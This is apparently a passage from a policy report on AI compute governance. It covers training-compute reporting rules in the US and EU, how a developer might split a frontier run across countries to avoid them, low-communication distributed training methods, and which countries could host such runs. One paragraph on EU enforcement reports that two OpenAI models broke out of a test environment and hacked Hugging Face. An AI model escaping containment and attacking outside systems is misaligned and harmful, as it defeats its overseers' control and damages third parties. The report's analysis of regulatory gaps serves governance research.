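Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, came much closer to a reporting system for compute. It required companies to tell the government when they were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP, and to report large computing clusters and their locations. A cluster counted if it could perform more than 10^20 operations per second, which is about 100,000 H100s at the speed used earlier, and if its machines were in a single data center and connected by fast links. Several smaller sites would not have counted as a cluster, even if they were training one model together.

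In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring regular reporting under the order, but it had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The revocation ended the first compute threshold any government had put into effect.

In 2021, worried about foreign hackers renting American servers, the government ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify who their foreign customers were. In 2023, Executive Order 14110 added a duty to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department proposed a rule combining the two in January 2024 but had not finalized it when Trump took office in 2025. Revoking Executive Order 14110 removed the basis for the training reports, but the 2021 order on identity checks remained.

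Even if the rule had been finished, it would not have covered American developers, because it applied only to foreign customers. For this reason, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Governing Through the Cloud* that it be extended to domestic customers.

### One firm with sites in three countries

Suppose a firm based in country A trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. It splits the work equally among three rented sites, one each in countries B, C and D. At the practical speed used earlier, about 11,600 H100s at each site would finish in 100 days. None of the four countries has a reporting rule. The firm's duties then depend on what it does with the model.

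If the firm sells the model in the EU, it must notify the Commission, because the total training compute is twelve times the European threshold. It must also appoint a representative in the EU, document the model and carry out the duties for models with systemic risk. Splitting the training across three countries doesn't remove any of these duties, but it might let the firm delay notification. The firm could say nothing during training, call the work development, and notify the Commission only as the launch approaches.

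**It sells the model only outside the EU.** The European duties for general-purpose models do not apply. If the firm has customers in Korea, the Korean ministry can ask for its risk management results. Customers in California might bring it under SB 53, and from January deploying the model in New York would bring it under the RAISE Act. If it sells only in countries without such laws, it owes no reports, but it would have to give up some of the richest markets in the world.

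Staying out of the EU market can also be difficult. A firm that publishes its model's weights for anyone to download has probably placed the model on that market. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, if the developer's licence clearly excludes the EU, a company that builds the model into a product for Europeans takes on the developer's duties. That company may know very little about how the model was trained.

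**It keeps the model for internal use.** This leaves the largest gap. The firm might use the model to write software, trade shares or speed up its own AI research without offering it to customers. In the EU, a model that never reaches the market mostly stays within the exemption for research and development. Article 2 covers some AI systems whose output people use in the EU, even if the company is abroad. But the main duties for such systems concern sensitive uses such as hiring, and for most of those uses the EU has postponed the duties until December 2027.

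The Act's preamble exempts models used purely for internal processes, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. A preamble can guide how a court reads a law, but it can't create a duty that the articles leave out, so the Commission would have a weak case if it relied on that statement against a firm with no European business.

The result changes if country A is the United States and the firm is a large developer in California. The firm must then send the state its regular summaries of risk from internal use, even though all the training happened abroad. If it signed the White House accord, its auditor and board committee should also review the model. Only home-country rules reliably apply to a model that stays inside the company, so the location of the developer's headquarters matters more here than the location of its chips.

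A developer could respond by moving its headquarters as well, but that would be far more disruptive than renting chips, since its staff, investors and contracts would have to follow. A new company could start in a permissive country, though it would still have to raise the money for the cluster.

The example also shows that a classic compute haven currently offers little. A firm that keeps its model in-house can avoid the European duties while training at home, if its home country has no such rule. Moving training abroad would matter more if governments adopted rules based on where computing takes place, such as a licence for every large run on their territory or a treaty cap that only some countries joined.

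### What cloud providers could record and report

Most of the laws above rely on developers to report on themselves. Cloud providers could be a second source, since they already record each customer's chip-hours for billing. Heim and colleagues conclude that providers could probably also tell training from inference (running a finished model) using technical data they already collect.

With that information, a provider could report the customer's identity, the kind of work and the approximate number of operations. Without access to the customer's code and data, it could not report what data the model was trained on or whether the developer had tested the model for dangerous abilities. The researchers hope that "confidential computing", which uses special hardware to protect data during processing, will eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else. For now, the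 authority would have to ask the developer about the model's safety.

The researchers also suggest that providers could check whether customers have the licences or reports they need, and cut off those without them. Many industries already work this way. Airlines check passengers' identities and refuse boarding, and banks keep customer records and act to block illicit payments.

A split run exposes the main weakness, because each provider in the example sees only 4 × 10^25 FLOP. If providers had to report customers at 10^26 FLOP, none of the three would report the firm. If the threshold were 10^25 FLOP, all three would, but providers would also have to report many less worrying customers, and some authority would still have to receive all three reports and realise that they concerned one model. Matching the reports would be harder if the firm had rented each site through a different subsidiary,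 so they would need to name the customer's ultimate parent company.

Some developers own their data centers, so they have no outside provider to report on them. Heim and colleagues argue that the same duties should apply to these developers, but self-reporting is a much weaker check.

### When provider, customer and site fall under different laws

Richardson and colleagues find that several governments can claim authority over one data center. This gives more governments a way to get information, but using it can conflict with another government's law.

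Suppose an American company operates the site in country B. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American investigators with a valid warrant or similar order can make the company hand over data it controls, even data stored abroad. That helps in a criminal case about a particular customer, but the Act does not require companies to report every large training run. Country B may forbid companies on its territory to give customer records to foreign authorities, in which case the company has to break one country's law or persuade a court to excuse it.

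Suppose a local company runs the site in country C. An American or European regulator has no direct authority over that company and would have to ask C's government for help. If C has no reporting rule, its government may have no power to collect the information, even if it wants to cooperate. In country D, a subsidiary of the developer owns the site. The regulator's best route to information about that site is through the parent company in country A, so it again has to rely on the developer's home government.

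A cloud company can solve part of this problem by requiring every customer to agree by contract that the company may pass usage totals to named regulators. This consent would release the company from ordinary duties of confidentiality, but it would not override a host country's ban on disclosure. The requirement also gives customers a reason to choose a provider that doesn't ask for consent.

For that reason, Heim and colleagues think several countries need to adopt their proposal together, or AI work will migrate to places with lighter oversight. They also acknowledge that American providers could lose business, because foreign governments may hesitate to buy cloud services from companies that report to Washington. This risk would be smaller if providers reported to the host government and governments then exchanged the data. Governments do this with bank account data under the Common Reporting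 Standard, but no comparable exchange exists for training runs.

### How an authority would find out and what it could collect

The EU has the strongest enforcement powers of any authority in the table. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine their developers (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models, sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Mätzler, who represents AI companies in the EU, took the requests as a sign that the office's very cooperative approach was ending.

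These powers help only once the office knows whom to ask. It has opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers, and companies that build products on someone else's model. A whistleblower is probably the most promising source on a secret foreign run, because a project of this size employs many people who know roughly how much compute it uses. The other channels depend on someone outside the developer having used or heard of the model, so they would rarely uncover a model kept in-house.

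The EU has already had trouble learning about events at a well-known company. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers took effect. A team that small will struggle to look for unreported runs abroad while also supervising the models that developers have declared.

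The maximum European fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, that is €300 million. A start-up with almost no revenue would face at most €15 million. At $2 per chip-hour, the run in the example would cost the start-up about $167 million, so the fine would add only about a tenth to that cost. European Union procedural rules also require the Commission to let the company respond to its preliminary findings before imposing a fine, which delays any penalty.

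The Commission would also have trouble collecting a fine from a foreign company. Courts in most countries refuse to enforce another state's public fines, so the Commission would need assets or payments within its reach. Its power to take a model off the market may therefore be more useful than the fine. That threat is serious for a company that depends on European customers. A company with no European customers could ignore it, but would seldom have to report to the EU anyway.

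California's penalties are lower, at up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can seek them, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025). But California can collect them more easily because the biggest developers have offices, bank accounts and staff there. The law also protects whistleblowers, so an engineer in San Francisco who works on an overseas cluster may be the person most likely to tell a regulator about it.

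## How one training run is split between distant sites

To train one model in several countries, a developer has to keep the copies at each site in sync. Until a few years ago, this took so much communication that nearly all the chips had to be close together. Newer methods let each site work alone for minutes at a time, and volunteers and start-ups have used them to train models over ordinary internet connections. Those models are still small compared with the leading ones, but large companies already split much bigger runs between sites linked by private cables.

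### Why ordinary training needs fast links

Developers usually split a run between groups of chips by data parallelism, in which every group holds a full copy of the model. At each step, the developer divides a batch of text between the groups. Each group uses its share to calculate a gradient, a list with one number per weight that shows how to adjust that weight to reduce the error. The groups then average their gradients and all make the same adjustment, so their copies stay identical.

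The groups have to do this at every step, and a large run has many steps. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, took about 235,000.

Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters (weights) and each site sends its gradient as 16-bit numbers. Each gradient is then 1,120 gigabits, which would take 112 seconds to send over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. If the chips need 10 seconds to compute a step, they will spend more than 90% of their time waiting. The problem is manageable inside a data center because the links are much faster. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, a single rack of 72 Nvidia chips can have 28.8 terabits per second of external connections, almost 3,000 times the capacity in this example.

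A developer with distant sites can either build much faster links between them or find a way to exchange less data. The biggest cloud companies are building faster links. Microsoft has signed contracts worth more than $10 billion with fibre companies to connect its data centers, the semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel said in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Developers who rent capacity in other countries are less likely to have such links, so low-communication training matters more to them.

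### How DiLoCo works

The best-known low-communication method is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023. One round of it works like this:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the weights.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the data for H steps, without contacting the others. H might be 30, 100 or 500.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with and sends the difference to the others or to a central server.
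4. The system averages these differences and feeds the average to an "outer optimiser", a rule for updating the shared weights. Every site receives the result and starts the next round.

Each round starts from shared weights θ, and after H steps site m has weights θ_m. The average difference across M sites is Δ = (1/M) × Σ(θ − θ_m). The simplest outer optimiser subtracts Δ from θ, which gives the average of the sites' weights. If one weight starts at 0.50 and two sites move it to 0.56 and 0.52, the new shared value is 0.54. DiLoCo instead uses Nesterov momentum, which also carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds. If those rounds raised this weight too, its new value will tend to be higher than 0.54.

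Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) found in *DiLoCo* that momentum worked clearly better than plain averaging. They trained a model with 150 million parameters on eight groups of chips that exchanged updates every 500 steps. The model reached a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary data parallelism with the same compute and data. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The sites can't work alone indefinitely, because their copies of the model drift apart, but exchanging updates every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%.

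These models were tiny, with at most 400 million parameters. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) tested how the results change with size. They used DiLoCo to train models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, syncing the copies every 30 steps. With eight copies, the smallest model's error was 3.9% higher than under ordinary training, but the largest model's was only 1.1% higher. With two copies, the error went from 0.7% higher for the smallest model to 0.1% lower for the largest. The researchers used these trends to predict results for models with 4 billion and 10 billion parameters, and the predictions were accurate.

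The quality penalty therefore grows with the number of sites and shrinks with the size of the model. If the trend continues, this favours a developer with a very large model and a handful of sites. But the trend would have to hold for models far larger than those tested. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest model whose training details Epoch AI knows, has 2 trillion parameters, 200 times as many as the largest model in that study.

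### What Streaming DiLoCo and Decoupled DiLoCo changed

DiLoCo cuts the total traffic, but in each exchange the sites still send the whole model at once while their chips sit idle. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) instead have the sites exchange a few layers of the model at a time, on a staggered schedule, which lowers the peak load on the connection. The sites continue training while the data travels and merge the update when it arrives. They also round each number they send to 4 bits.

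In the main test, the researchers trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 250 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Ordinary data parallelism exchanged 4,418 terabytes during training and Streaming DiLoCo exchanged 11, and both reached the same final error. A simulation of a 100-billion-parameter model suggested that Streaming DiLoCo could keep the chips busy 95% of the time with connections of 1 to 5 gigabits per second, while ordinary data parallelism would need about 300. The simulation left out the networks inside each data center, and most of the training experiments used only two copies of the model.

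A later test showed that these changes depend on each other. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) tested the overlap between training and communication on its own, with details checked with the original researchers. Training diverged, meaning the error shot up and did not recover, after about 900 steps, or about 500 with the original paper's settings. Exchanging the model in pieces seems to keep the process stable.

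Streaming DiLoCo still requires the sites to stay in step, so a breakdown at one site can hold up all the others. Decoupled DiLoCo removes that requirement. A central program, the "syncer", collects each piece of the model from whichever sites are ready. It can proceed with only one site, but waits briefly for more if there is time. It gives more weight to sites that have processed more data, and sends the merged piece back while the sites continue training. A site that has failed catches up when it returns.

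*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) simulated a system of 1.2 million chips in which each chip failed about once a year, so a chip failed somewhere every minute or less. Eight decoupled groups spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 58% for ordinary training, even when it could continue with fewer chips after a failure. In real training runs, models with up to 9 billion parameters did about as well on standard tests as conventionally trained ones. The team also combined two generations of Google's AI chips in one run, which suggests that the sites don't all need the same hardware.

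*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google also used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States. The regions were connected at 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which the post describes as fairly achievable with the internet connections data centers already have. It reports that training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation.

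When a run is spread over several countries, tolerance for failures may matter as much as the lower traffic. If a host government orders its site to stop, the other sites can still finish the run, though more slowly. Under ordinary data parallelism, the developer would at least have to pause the run and reorganise it.

### How long the sites have to wait

Low-communication training makes distance manageable because the sites exchange updates only occasionally. For a model with 70 billion parameters, an update compressed to 4 bits per parameter is 280 gigabits, which takes roughly 28 seconds to send at 10 gigabits per second. If a site computes 100 steps of 10 seconds each between exchanges, it works for 1,000 seconds and then waits for 28, which is less than 3% of the total time. If the sites exchanged an update of the same size after every step, they would spend almost three quarters of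 their time waiting.

The calculation leaves out several things:

- The merged update has to come back to each site. If that takes another 28 seconds and can't overlap with the sending, the pause rises to about 5%.
- A central server that receives updates from four sites at once needs four times the capacity of a single link.
- Real connections rarely run at full speed, and some sites will finish their steps later than others.
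- Waiting time is not the only cost, since infrequent exchanges can also make the finished model slightly worse.

A site can, however, avoid most of the pause by continuing to train while the data travels, as in Streaming DiLoCo. Distance adds little delay. A signal in optical fibre takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres, so a site 10,000 kilometres away adds about a twentieth of a second each way.

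Model size matters much more. An update for a model with 1 trillion parameters would take 400 seconds to send over the same link, so with the same 1,000 seconds of work between exchanges, the sites would lose 29% of their time. A link of 100 gigabits per second would cut that loss to below 4%. Such a link is large for a single customer but only one two-thousandth of the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable. Communication is therefore unlikely to rule out a country with good international cables, though it could rule out one that depends on satellites or a single weak link.

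### How large the published runs are

Several groups have trained language models over the internet and published the details. The compute figures below are estimates based on a common rule of thumb, six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Grok 4, at roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP, represents the frontier, meaning the most compute-intensive models.

| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | Participants | Compute (FLOP) | Grok 4 used about |
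|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 14 nodes with 112 H100s | 6 × 10^22 | 8,000 times as much |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Up to 20 at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips | 4.8 × 10^23 | 1,000 times as much |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 330 nodes, mostly with consumer chips | 2.6 × 10^22 | 19,000 times as much |

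INTELLECT-1, by the start-up Prime Intellect, was an early demonstration that DiLoCo works across continents. Its sites trained for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent about 8 minutes synchronising.

Covenant-72B reduced the pauses considerably. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants trained for 20 minutes and then exchanged updates in only 70 seconds, losing about 5.5% of their time. Their connections were home-grade, with at most 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. To shorten the exchanges, each participant sent only the largest changes, about one in every 64, and saved the rest for later rounds.

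Anyone with suitable chips could join the Covenant-72B run, and at least 70 participants joined at some point. The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained conventionally on almost twice as much text, scored 65.6%. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. This is good evidence that splitting a run over slow connections need not ruin the model. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, so matching it is weak evidence of how the method would perform at the frontier.

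*Agora* (2026), a paper by the start-up Pluralis Research, describes a different approach, used to train Pluralis-8B. Each participant held one stage of the model rather than a full copy, and passed its results to the next stage. This allowed consumer chips with little memory to contribute. The run lasted 40 days, with participants joining and leaving throughout.

Even Covenant-72B used only about a twentieth of the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Large companies have split much bigger runs over faster links, but they disclose less about them. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several neighbouring data center buildings. Epoch AI reports that in May 2025 Nvidia tested a 340-billion-parameter model on two data centers 1,000 kilometres apart. No published run has combined frontier-scale compute with the slow connections that a developer might have to use between countries.

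### Epoch AI's design for 23 linked sites

With enough fibre, a developer may not need low-communication training. Epoch AI outlined a design for a 10-gigawatt training run split across 23 sites in the eastern United States, each next to a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity. About 4,800 kilometres of fibre would connect the sites in a ring. Together, the sites could perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP in around 100 days, about 100 times the compute used to train Grok 4.

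The researchers assumed a model with 72 trillion parameters and ordinary data parallelism, in which the sites exchange gradients at every step. Each step would take about 5 seconds to compute. To lengthen the run by no more than 5%, the sites would have to finish every exchange within a quarter of a second. Signals would take about 24 milliseconds to cover the whole network, which leaves enough time. But each site would need a connection of 6 petabits per second to each of its neighbours, about 30 times the capacity of the transatlantic cable MAREA.

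The network linking the sites would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers. Epoch AI concludes that the plan is technically feasible and that a shortage of power at any one site is unlikely to slow AI development much. It still expects companies to prefer single large campuses where they can get the power, because a split run is harder to manage and has more points of failure. Companies would use linked sites mainly for runs that need more than 10 gigawatts.

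All 23 sites are in one country, so the study is only indirect evidence about compute havens. A developer could not copy this design across an ocean with existing cables, and building the necessary fibre over land borders would require permits from every government along the route. If the sites exchanged 4-bit updates every 100 steps, the same model would need only about 12 terabits per second to keep the pauses near 5%, by the simplified arithmetic above. A modern undersea cable could carry that, although it would take up a noticeable share of the cable's capacity. But no published experiment has used low-communication training on a model anywhere near that size.

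### A few large sites or thousands of small ones

Kryś and colleagues suggest separate names for two kinds of training that people often confuse. Training is "distributed" when one organisation coordinates several distant clusters, and "decentralised" when a community contributes the chips and nobody is in charge. A developer using compute havens would be doing distributed training. INTELLECT-1, Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B are closer to decentralised training, although each still had some central coordination.

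Splitting a run between a few large sites is much easier than splitting it among thousands of small contributors, because a larger number of model copies diverge more, which lowers quality. Epoch AI estimates from the results of Charles and colleagues that training with eight copies instead of one takes 1.5 times the compute for the same result. By the same rule, four copies would take only about 30% more compute than a conventional run, and 10,000 would take six times as much if the pattern continued that far. The penalty may be smaller for very large models.

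Small contributors also have slow connections. At a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, ordinary data parallelism would take about 5,000 years to train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3. Low-communication training removes much of that delay, but the organisers must cope with unreliable machines and strangers who might submit useless or harmful updates. Covenant-72B used a scoring system to filter out such updates. A developer who rents four clusters can instead rely on contracts and install the same software at every site.

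The biggest obstacle for volunteer networks is finding enough chips. The largest active network that Epoch AI found in late 2025 delivered about 9 × 10^17 operations per second. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take three and a half years at that rate. The compute behind these projects has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier models. At those rates, the volunteer projects would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that they can attract enough hardware to do so this decade. At its peak, Folding@home, which used volunteers' computers for protein research, could have completed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days.

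A volunteer network does not need a haven, since its chips can be in homes and offices anywhere, including in countries with strict rules. Regulators would have to deal with many small contributors, most of whom would be doing nothing unusual, whereas a run at a few large foreign sites gives them fewer and larger targets. Even if a 10^26 FLOP run were split among four countries, someone would have to sell, install and power thousands of chips in each of them.

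### Why reinforcement learning needs less traffic

This section has so far covered pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Developers increasingly follow it with reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a problem, such as a mathematical or coding task, and software scores them. The developer then adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely.

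Generating the attempts usually takes more chip time than adjusting the weights, and it is easy to divide among sites. Each site can produce attempts independently and send back only text and scores. Even an attempt the length of a short book takes up less than a megabyte, while the full weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. The sites need regular copies of the updated weights, but they can usually work with a version two to five steps old, so the chips can keep working while new weights are being sent.

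Prime Intellect used this approach for INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters. More than 800 nodes took part, and those generating attempts used about four times as much compute as those adjusting the weights. Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though they note that the cause may have been the training recipe rather than the splitting. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3, the larger successor, at a central site.

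If reinforcement learning takes up a growing share of training compute, developers will find it easier to split runs between countries. They could pretrain a model at one well-connected site and use scattered sites for the rest of the training. Transformer quotes Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, as warning that these effects are highly uncertain.

### Compute structuring, detectability and shutting a run down

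In autumn 2024, before the technology worked well, Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* argued that any rule requiring cloud providers to check only very large customers would show developers how to avoid the checks. It also said that splitting runs to avoid the checks might never be practical, because nobody knew whether developers could combine data centers with different owners, how far apart the sites could be, or whether they could mix different kinds of chips. Since then, Covenant-72B has been trained on chips from dozens of owners, INTELLECT-1 has been trained across continents, and Google has mixed chip generations, all with fairly small models.

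Kryś and colleagues think compute structuring, or dividing a run between providers, has become more feasible because low-communication training removes most of the engineering difficulty. They expect it to be hard to detect unless cloud providers share information. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its researchers' papers, Rahman's modelling in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* suggests that splitting a run raises its cost but does not keep it below legal thresholds.

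*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that frontier runs could become harder to detect physically within a decade if distributed training continues to scale. It also discusses the more radical view of the critic Mueller, who argues that AI compute is simply distributed computing and that governing it would require unrealistic control over computing in general.

This seems too pessimistic for runs at a few large sites, because a cluster of several thousand chips still occupies a recognisable industrial building with a grid connection. But an inspector can no longer judge the size of a run from one building, since a site that looks modest may be part of a much larger run. The American rule on linked data centers addresses this problem for export controls.

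Kryś and colleagues are also concerned about "shutdownability", a government's ability to stop a dangerous model from training or running. They worry most about a fully decentralised network, in which participants coordinate directly with each other and no company or server can switch it off. No one had fully achieved this when they wrote in 2025, but several start-ups aimed to. They estimated that start-ups in this field had raised about $145 million.

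A run split between a few countries is easier to stop, because one developer is in charge of it. The developer's home country can order it to stop, or the authorities in the country hosting the central server can disconnect the server. Closing a single site achieves less than it used to, because a run using Decoupled DiLoCo can continue without it. If the home country is unwilling to act, other governments would probably need most of the host countries to cooperate within the few months that the run lasts.

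### The argument that owners can still be monitored

Many specialists think these fears are overstated. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, told Transformer that only around a dozen companies own enough data center capacity to train a frontier model, even if they combine several sites. Governments can track those companies' chip purchases wherever the chips end up. Companies that rent out capacity know who their large customers are, and could share that information to stop anyone from secretly dividing a run among several providers. Secret construction is also unlikely, because even the smaller sites would be conspicuous and need large amounts of new fibre between them.

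Most of this is still true. Kryś and colleagues agree that the biggest cloud companies will probably stay ahead, partly because they can adopt any improvement the volunteer projects make. They also expect export controls on chips to remain useful, since a split run needs at least as much compute as a run at a single site.

Whether a split training run needs new fibre depends on its design. Designs like Epoch AI's, with a connection of 6 petabits per second between neighbouring sites, would need it, but Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions without new cables. Compute providers have no arrangement yet for sharing customer information.

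A more basic limitation is that the argument is about frontier models, while legal thresholds are fixed. Epoch AI estimated that the world had computing power equivalent to about 15.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. The 29,000 needed to perform 10^26 FLOP in 100 days were less than 0.2% of that, and the share falls as companies install more chips. Probably well over a dozen owners already have enough capacity for a run of that size, and their number will keep growing even if frontier training stays concentrated among a few companies. Governments that want to track every run above 10^26 FLOP will therefore have to watch more and more owners, including some in countries that have never regulated AI.

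## Which countries combine chips, power, connections and light regulation

Few countries have the thousands of advanced chips that even one part of a split run needs. Among ten candidate hosts, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates come closest to combining chips, power, connections and light regulation, followed by Saudi Arabia and India. Paraguay and Ethiopia have some of the world's cheapest electricity, but no publicly known AI cluster that could handle even a quarter of a 10^26 FLOP run.

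### Where cloud companies rent out AI chips

In *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins made the first attempt to map rentable AI chips by country. In October 2023 they went through the websites and customer interfaces of six large cloud companies: Amazon, Microsoft and Google from the United States, and Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China. They listed every "cloud region", a group of linked data centers that customers can choose as a location, and noted which Nvidia chips each offered.

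The six companies had 187 regions in 39 countries. Customers could rent AI chips in 101 of those regions, spread over 30 countries, and the United States and China had almost half of the 101. The H100, then Nvidia's best chip, was available in only nine regions, eight of them American and one Dutch. The researchers sorted countries into three groups:

- The "Compute North" consists of 17 countries where customers could rent A100s (from 2020) or H100s, which are suitable for training large models.
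- The "Compute South" consists of 13 countries that had only the V100, a 2017 chip better suited to running finished models.
- The "Compute Desert" is everywhere else.

Of the ten candidates, only India was in the Compute North. Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Saudi Arabia and Thailand were in the Compute South. The United Arab Emirates had three cloud regions, none with AI chips, and Kazakhstan, Paraguay and Ethiopia had no cloud regions.

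The census is seriously limited because it counts regions rather than chips, so a region with a few dozen A100s counts as much as one with 20,000. Cloud companies keep their chip counts highly confidential, and none of the ten experts the researchers interviewed would give a figure. The census also leaves out Google's own AI chips, smaller cloud companies, private clusters and government supercomputers. Finland therefore falls in the Compute Desert, even though it hosts LUMI, a European supercomputer with 11,912 AI-capable AMD chips.

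The interviews suggest why training capacity is so concentrated. Chatbots and voice assistants work better when the servers are near their users, so companies spread the chips for that work around the world. Training can happen almost anywhere, so developers in other countries sent their training runs to the big American clusters. Their willingness to train far from home helps a would-be haven, but it would have to compete with the clusters they already use.

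The same team, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, repeated the exercise in *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), adding three European cloud companies. They estimate that the nine companies have about 70% of the world market. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that the team found 225 regions, of which 132 had AI chips. The number of countries with chips had risen only from 30 to 33, but 24 of them could now support training, up from 17. Some of that increase may come from the wider coverage. Brazil was the only host in South America, and South Africa the only one in Africa.

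The 2025 paper also covers who owns the data centers and who makes the chips in them. If a country needs domestic cloud companies as well as data centers to count as "compute sovereign", only the United States, China and a handful of European countries qualify. None of the ten candidates qualifies, at least based on the companies in the census.

### What newer data on AI clusters adds

Unlike the census, data on individual clusters can show their size. According to Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country*, the United States had about three quarters of the world's AI cluster performance in May 2025, and China had 15%. That dataset covered only 10–20% of global capacity, according to Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters* page, and Epoch AI has since stopped updating it. The shares are probably about right for the largest countries but much less reliable for small ones, where a single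 missing cluster could change a country's share substantially.

Epoch AI's newer database covers 99 AI data centers with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of computing power. Epoch AI estimates the size of each site from satellite images, building permits and company statements. It finds that most are in the United States, and the foreign examples it names are two sites in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore.

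Poor countries have very little data center capacity of any kind. According to the World Bank, low-income countries had less than 0.1% of the world's co-location capacity (data center space that companies rent for their own machines) in June 2025. Lower-middle-income countries had 5% and high-income countries had 77%. The bank also points out that computing is easy to trade across borders, so a government that wants AI services does not have to build data centers at home.

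The Gulf states and India have the biggest plans among the candidates. Epoch AI lists these projects:

- The United Arab Emirates plans a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi by about 2030, with 1 gigawatt of it for OpenAI's Stargate project.
- In Saudi Arabia, the state-owned company Humain plans up to 500 megawatts by 2030, starting with 18,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Another company, DataVolt, plans 1.5 gigawatts at Neom, the new city on the Red Sea.
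- Reliance Industries plans a 1-gigawatt site at Jamnagar in western India, which Epoch AI expected to open in 2027.

Announcements like these are weak evidence of future capacity. The American-owned company Scala proposed a 5-gigawatt campus in Brazil in 2024, according to IFP, a Washington think tank, but the country still had little AI capacity in the 2025 census. Firm commitments tend to be smaller. Asharq Al-Awsat's *AWS to Launch First Cloud Infrastructure Region in Saudi Arabia in December* (2026) reports that Amazon and Humain will provide up to 50 megawatts in the kingdom's first "AI Zone" by 2028. That is a tenth of Humain's target, but still enough for a 10^26 FLOP run.

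The US government's influence over a cluster depends on who operates it as well as where it is. Richardson and colleagues found that in 26 countries, American companies accounted for all the data center investment with an American or Chinese operator. Chinese companies accounted for all of it in only eight, including Ghana, Zambia, Senegal and Bangladesh. The US government would have less influence over clusters in those eight countries, but they are also among the least likely to have a big cluster soon.

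### What the law requires in each candidate country

None of the ten candidates is known to require developers to report large training runs. Several have no general AI law, and the others regulate how people use AI systems more than how developers train them.

Kazakhstan has gone furthest in regulating AI. Its law *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025) took effect on 18 January 2026 and sorts AI systems into three levels of risk. According to EY's *Law on artificial intelligence Kazakhstan* (2025), the owner of a system decides which level it belongs to. AIPPI's *Kazakhstan Adopts its First AI Law* explains that owners must manage risks over the system's whole life and keep documentation. The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems that also count as critical information infrastructure. Yekaterina Khamidullina, writing for the legal directory Chambers, says these systems need an audit by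 specialists and technical records describing their architecture, algorithms and data.

An auditor with those records could learn a lot about how a developer trained a model. But the duties depend on the system's risk level, not on training compute, and a foreign developer renting a cluster for three months could argue that it is not operating a high-risk system in Kazakhstan. Although the law is stricter than most of the others here, it would probably not cover a large training run for an overseas customer.

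The position in the other candidates, apart from Saudi Arabia, is looser:

- India published guidelines in November 2025 that rely on existing laws and voluntary commitments.
- The United Arab Emirates has a 2024 charter of voluntary principles, and its data protection law covers personal data that developers use for training.
- Brazil's Senate passed a bill in December 2024 that would regulate AI systems according to risk. The lower house had not voted on it by the end of 2025.
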